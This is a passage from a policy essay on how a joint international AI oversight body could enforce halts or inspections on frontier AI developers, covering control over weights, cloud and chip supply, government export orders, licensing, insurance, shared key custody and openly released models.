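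Both arguments apply to AI, but less strongly. The United States would probably never join a body that could halt American developers against its government's will. But halting a developer is less serious than going to war, and inspecting one is less serious still. The founders of an AI body could let a host government block the permanent withdrawal of a model but not an inspection or a three-day suspension. If a government could also veto inspections, the body could not even warn its other members.

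### Who controls a frontier model

A developer can block an order without a vote if nobody else can carry it out. The table shows who else has some control over a frontier model.

| What is needed | Who holds it | What the holder can refuse | What the holder can do if the developer refuses to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | The developer's security staff, and cloud companies that store copies | To lock away or delete a copy | A cloud company can block access to the copies it stores |
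| Data centres | The developer or a landlord, and a power company | Entry, or electricity | Cut the power, perhaps to other customers too |
| Cloud contracts | Companies such as Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle | More computing power, or to resell the model | Suspend the developer's account within hours |
| Chips | Nvidia and a few other designers and manufacturers | New deliveries and technical support | Slow down later models |
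| Key engineers | The engineers themselves | To start, stop or repair a run | Resign, or report the refusal |
| Shareholders | Founders, investors and the public | New money, or their votes | Replace the directors, usually over weeks or months |
| Host government | Ministers, regulators and courts | Licences and permission to export | Order a halt, fine the company or seize equipment, if the law allows |

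In November 2023, OpenAI's board used its full legal authority to dismiss Sam Altman, but it could not make the decision last without the support of Microsoft and the company's employees. Microsoft, which supplied OpenAI's computing power, offered Altman a job and said it would hire his colleagues too. According to press reports, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to go with him. Within five days, the board had agreed to take him back. A joint body would have less authority over the company than its board had, and an unpopular halt could meet the same resistance.

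Engineers can also help the body by refusing to work on a forbidden run or by reporting it. But OpenAI's dismissal of three employees in 2026 may have made others less willing to do so.

Shareholders are a weak check, at least on a company that has just raised money. Anthropic raised $81 billion when it went public on 19 November 2026, a record according to WPXI, so a threat to withhold new money would have little effect on it for some time.

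### When the host government overrules the company

The US government has shown how quickly it can act. At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June 2026, Anthropic received an export control directive to cut off every foreign national, including its own foreign employees, from its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) said it had to disable both models for all customers to be sure of complying. The company presumably could not quickly check the nationality of hundreds of millions of people.

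Anthropic complied with the order even though it thought the order was wrong. The government had given it only verbal evidence that someone could get around Fable's safeguards, and the company said that other public models could find the same minor software flaws. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) reports that the warning came from Amazon. Amazon invests in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing power, so a joint body might also learn of problems from a developer's suppliers.

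In late June the government let about 100 American organisations use Mythos again, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). It lifted the controls on 30 June. The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes a letter in which the commerce secretary said Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity, and work with the government on the release of future models. The government had obtained a vague sort of standing commitment in 18 days.

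Two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit the release of its next model, GPT-5.6. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that the US government had never before asked a company to restrict a model before its launch. Quartz (2026) reported that the first release went to about 20 partners and that Altman told staff the government was approving access "customer by customer". OpenAI described the restriction as voluntary, according to Fortune (2026), but it had good reason to agree after what had happened to Anthropic two weeks earlier.

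The government ended the restriction in early July after further tests. OpenAI had sent technical experts to Washington, where they stayed to answer the testers' questions, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The government therefore needed OpenAI's help to evaluate a model it had the power to restrict.

These cases are good evidence that a government can control who uses a finished model, but weaker evidence that it can halt a training run, because neither company had to stop training. The government's motives were also open to question, because the Pentagon had already labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk (Zafar, 2026, *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access*). If a joint body relied on the same government to enforce its orders, developers might suspect that a halt had more to do with such a dispute than with safety.

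### When a government forbids compliance

A government can also override a developer's promise to a joint body. If a British inspector had been examining Mythos for the body on the evening of 12 June, Anthropic would have had to cut off her access. US export law generally treats showing controlled technology to a foreigner as an export, even in California.

A government might also forbid a halt. InfoCom reported that Trump has argued for lighter rules by citing the risk of China catching up. If the body ordered a halt at a tense moment in that competition, his administration could tell the developer to continue and declare the run essential to national defence.

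A contract with the body would not help much, because courts rarely make a company break the law of the country where it operates. Companies given conflicting orders by two authorities usually obey the one that can hurt them more. In 2018 the United States withdrew from a nuclear agreement with Iran and threatened to sanction foreign companies that traded there. A European Union law forbade European companies to comply with those sanctions, but the French oil company Total and several other large companies left Iran anyway, because staying would have put their access to American banks and customers at risk.

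The body could protect itself in part by employing inspectors from each host country. An order like the one in June would then leave some inspectors in place, though they might not be allowed to tell their foreign colleagues what they found. The body could also ask the host government to countersign the developer's commitment and promise not to forbid certain steps, such as inspections and short suspensions. Britain or France might sign this more readily than the United States or China, which host most of the major developers.

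The developer should also promise to tell the body within a day if a government has blocked an order, unless the law forbids that too. Otherwise its competitors might keep their own training halted for weeks while it carried on.

### Orders to cloud and chip companies

A body that cannot rely on the developer's staff could send its order to the cloud company that rents out the machines. The developer would agree in its cloud contract that the company may suspend its account when the body certifies that the developer has refused a valid order. The cloud company's engineers would then stop the run.

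A hosting company can cut off a customer quickly. In January 2021 Amazon stopped hosting the social network Parler little more than a day after warning it, and Parler was offline for about five weeks. A frontier developer would have much more trouble finding a new host, because it needs tens of thousands of connected chips.

Ownership is the main obstacle to having cloud companies suspend a developer's training on the body's orders. Google, a frontier developer that owns part of Anthropic, designs its own chips and runs its own data centres, so no independent cloud company could suspend its training. Other developers rent from several suppliers, so the body would need the same suspension clause in every contract. A supplier would also be cutting off one of its best customers, and would want protection from a lawsuit if the order proved mistaken.

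Chip suppliers' influence works more slowly. Suppose a developer has a million chips and adds 50,000 a month. If deliveries stop, after one month it still has 95 per cent of the chips it would otherwise have had, and after six months 77 per cent. The shortfall would hurt its next model but hardly affect a training run already under way.

Chips can also help the body check whether a run has stopped. Belfield describes a proposal to send coded challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that answers late may be busy with an undeclared training run, and the auditor learns nothing about the work itself. If a developer that has promised to halt is secretly using a share *s* of its chips, the chance that a test of *n* random chips includes at least one of them is

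1 − (1 − s)ⁿ

With 50 tests, the auditor would have a 99.5 per cent chance of picking at least one chip in use for a hidden run if the run used a tenth of the developer's chips, but only about a 39 per cent chance if it used a hundredth. A large run would be hard to hide in this way, provided the auditor had a complete list of the chips and the tests worked reliably.

### Licences and insurance

A licensing law makes it illegal to train or sell a frontier model without permission, and the licensing authority could agree to suspend permission when the joint body finds a serious danger. Licensing works best when several countries issue their own licences, so that one can act if another delays. In March 2019, for example, a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia, five months after another had crashed in Indonesia. China grounded the aircraft the next day and the European Union the day after that.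 The American regulator, which had left much of the safety assessment to Boeing's own employees, grounded it a day after the European Union did.

Foreign authorities could likewise close their markets to an AI model before its home government was ready to act. But they could not stop the developer from training the model or using it internally. Only the host country's licence matters for those activities, so the oversight body would still depend on that country's government.

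Insurance could put pressure on a developer without a new order each time. The law would require developers to insure against harm to others, and insurers would cover only those that obeyed the joint body. Shipping has a similar system, in which twelve mutual insurers cover about 90 per cent of the world's ocean-going tonnage and many ports turn away ships without cover. In December 2022 a group of Western countries used this system to limit the price of Russian oil by letting insurers cover only cargoes sold below a cap. Many shipowners complied, but Russia also assembled a "shadow fleet" of old tankers that were insured elsewhere or barely insured.

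AI insurers would have an even harder job, because they have few past losses to base premiums on. In late 2025, several American insurers asked regulators for permission to exclude AI claims from ordinary business policies, according to press reports. No insurer could cover the worst disasters, and a rich developer might go uninsured if the law allowed it. Withdrawing a policy also doesn't shut down the model. Insurance is therefore better suited to enforcing everyday duties, such as keeping complete logs, than to forcing a halt in an emergency.

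### Shared custody of the weights

Developers could encrypt their model weights so that nobody can load the model alone. One method, which the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979, splits the key among several holders. The simplest version uses a straight line. Say the key is 7, and the line is

f(x) = 7 + 4x

The developer gets the value at x = 1, which is 11, and the joint body gets the value at x = 2, which is 15. Together they can draw the line and follow it back to x = 0, where they find the 7. With only one point, a holder cannot tell which of the many possible lines is right. Real systems use very large numbers and a form of arithmetic in which one share reveals nothing about the key.

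The body would release its share for a month at a time, and only to secure chips that erase it afterwards. If the developer ignored an order, the body would not release the share again, and the developer could not reload the model. A third share could go to another holder, such as a court-appointed trustee, with any two of the three enough to load a model, so that a breakdown at the body would not shut down every model. The developer might object, since the body and the trustee could then open its weights without its involvement.

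Joint control of nuclear weapons is a precedent. Between 1958 and 1963 Britain had 60 American Thor missiles, and a launch required a British officer and an American officer to turn separate keys, so neither government could fire them alone. The arrangement depended on having American officers at the launch sites rather than on a promise to consult Washington first.

Shared custody is vulnerable because a model has to be decrypted to run. The developer's engineers also create the weights during training and could keep a copy from before they were locked. Shared custody would need special hardware from the first day of training, and no frontier developer is known to give an outsider such control. It would also achieve little if thieves could take the weights. According to Belfield, no AI company in 2024 could reliably defend against criminal gangs or dishonest employees, let alone a foreign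 state. Companies may have improved since, but Anthropic was still strengthening protection of its weights in November 2026, InfoCom reported, and gave this as a reason for delaying its next model.

### The body's own money and engineers

An endowment would make a body less dependent on its members' goodwill than annual fees would. Developers would pay a large sum once, and the return would fund the body. At a return of 4 per cent a year, the hypothetical budget of $200 million would require an endowment of $5 billion, about 6 per cent of what Anthropic raised on the stock market. A developer that disliked an investigation could leave the body but could not take its money back.

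Money would also help with hiring. Karpf points to Anthropic advertisements for entry-level jobs that pay around $400,000, and argues that an evaluator earning a fifth of that will eventually apply for one. The body could afford to pay fifty engineers $400,000 each, which would take $20 million a year, a tenth of the hypothetical budget. It could not match the eight- or nine-figure offers that the most sought-after engineers receive, and would need people who wanted the work for other reasons.

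Karpf also quotes the writer SE Gyges, who objects that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. An endowment would not change this, since METR already takes no money from AI companies.

The body would depend less on a developer's explanations if it employed its own engineers. They should know how to read the company's logs and stop a run safely, and should have practiced both. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps at least two inspectors at every operating nuclear plant. They can enter most areas unannounced, and must normally move to another plant after seven years so that they do not grow too close to the people they inspect. AI inspectors might have to move sooner, because the technology changes faster and the companies they inspect would try to hire them.

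But inspectors with full access may still be unable to stop a developer, which controls their accounts and could close them in minutes. Nuclear inspectors are effective because their agency can shut the plant. An AI body without legal powers could come closest to this if a cloud company agreed to act at its inspectors' request. Of all these remedies, combining inspectors with such an agreement would give the body the fastest way to stop a developer that rents its machines, but it would still need the host government to stop one that owns them.

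### Developers that never join

A halt among members may let a developer outside the body take the lead. Amodei said in November 2026 that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones, according to WPXI. If the lead is six months and Chinese developers keep their pace, a two-month halt reduces it to four, and three such halts eliminate it. The actual loss would probably be smaller, because followers learn from the leaders' products and would have less to copy during a halt. Members could still halt briefly a few times without losing the lead, and the body should save these halts for serious dangers.

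InfoCom reported that Amodei wants to protect the lead by stopping shipments of chips and chip-making equipment to China and cutting off Chinese companies' remote access to data centres. This would give members more time, but it would also remove the best incentive anyone could offer Chinese developers to join. Several researchers have proposed compute-based treaties under which a country gets chips if it accepts oversight. If China cannot buy the chips whatever it does, it has no such reason to admit inspectors.

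Access to customers is another incentive. PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) summarises a commentary by Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr, who want countries such as India, Japan, Brazil and the EU members to open their combined markets only to models that pass mandatory tests and independent audits. This would apply to American and Chinese developers whether or not they had joined an oversight body.

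There is some evidence that China can give way to such pressure. For more than a decade it refused to let American inspectors examine the auditors of Chinese companies listed in New York. In 2020 Congress passed a law that would remove those companies from American exchanges if the refusal lasted three years. In 2022 the inspectors got full access for the first time. But China may value the secrecy of its most advanced AI far more than that of its auditors' files. The pressure also works only on companies that want foreign customers, so it would not work on a military laboratory.

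A Chinese developer could start by signing the Paris declaration, which is still open to new endorsements, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. It would probably want its government's approval first, for the same reasons that an American company would be reluctant to defy Washington.

### Openly released models

Most of the holders in the table lose their influence once a developer publishes a model's weights. In February 2023 Meta shared the weights of its first Llama model with selected researchers. About a week later someone posted them online, and Meta's takedown requests did not remove all the copies.

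Controls on chips do not help much either. At one byte per parameter, a model with a trillion parameters needs a terabyte of memory, which 13 Nvidia H100 chips with 80 gigabytes each can provide. Even the strictest proposed treaty would let anyone keep 16 such chips without monitoring. Users can also retrain an open model to remove its refusals, so safeguards added before release may not last.

The body could ask cloud companies not to run a dangerous open model, and websites not to distribute it. These requests would keep the model away from casual users and make large-scale misuse harder, but they would not stop a determined group with its own machines. An order to a developer would not be much use after the model is published, and developers outside the body would not have to obey one.

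The remaining option is to prepare for the model's release. If open models trail the best closed ones by some months, tests of the closed models show roughly what everyone will soon be able to do. According to Gold, Anthropic at first gave Mythos only to selected partners so that they could secure critical software. A joint oversight body could organise a similar head start whenever a member's model reached a dangerous new ability. It would need only the test results and a list of people to warn.
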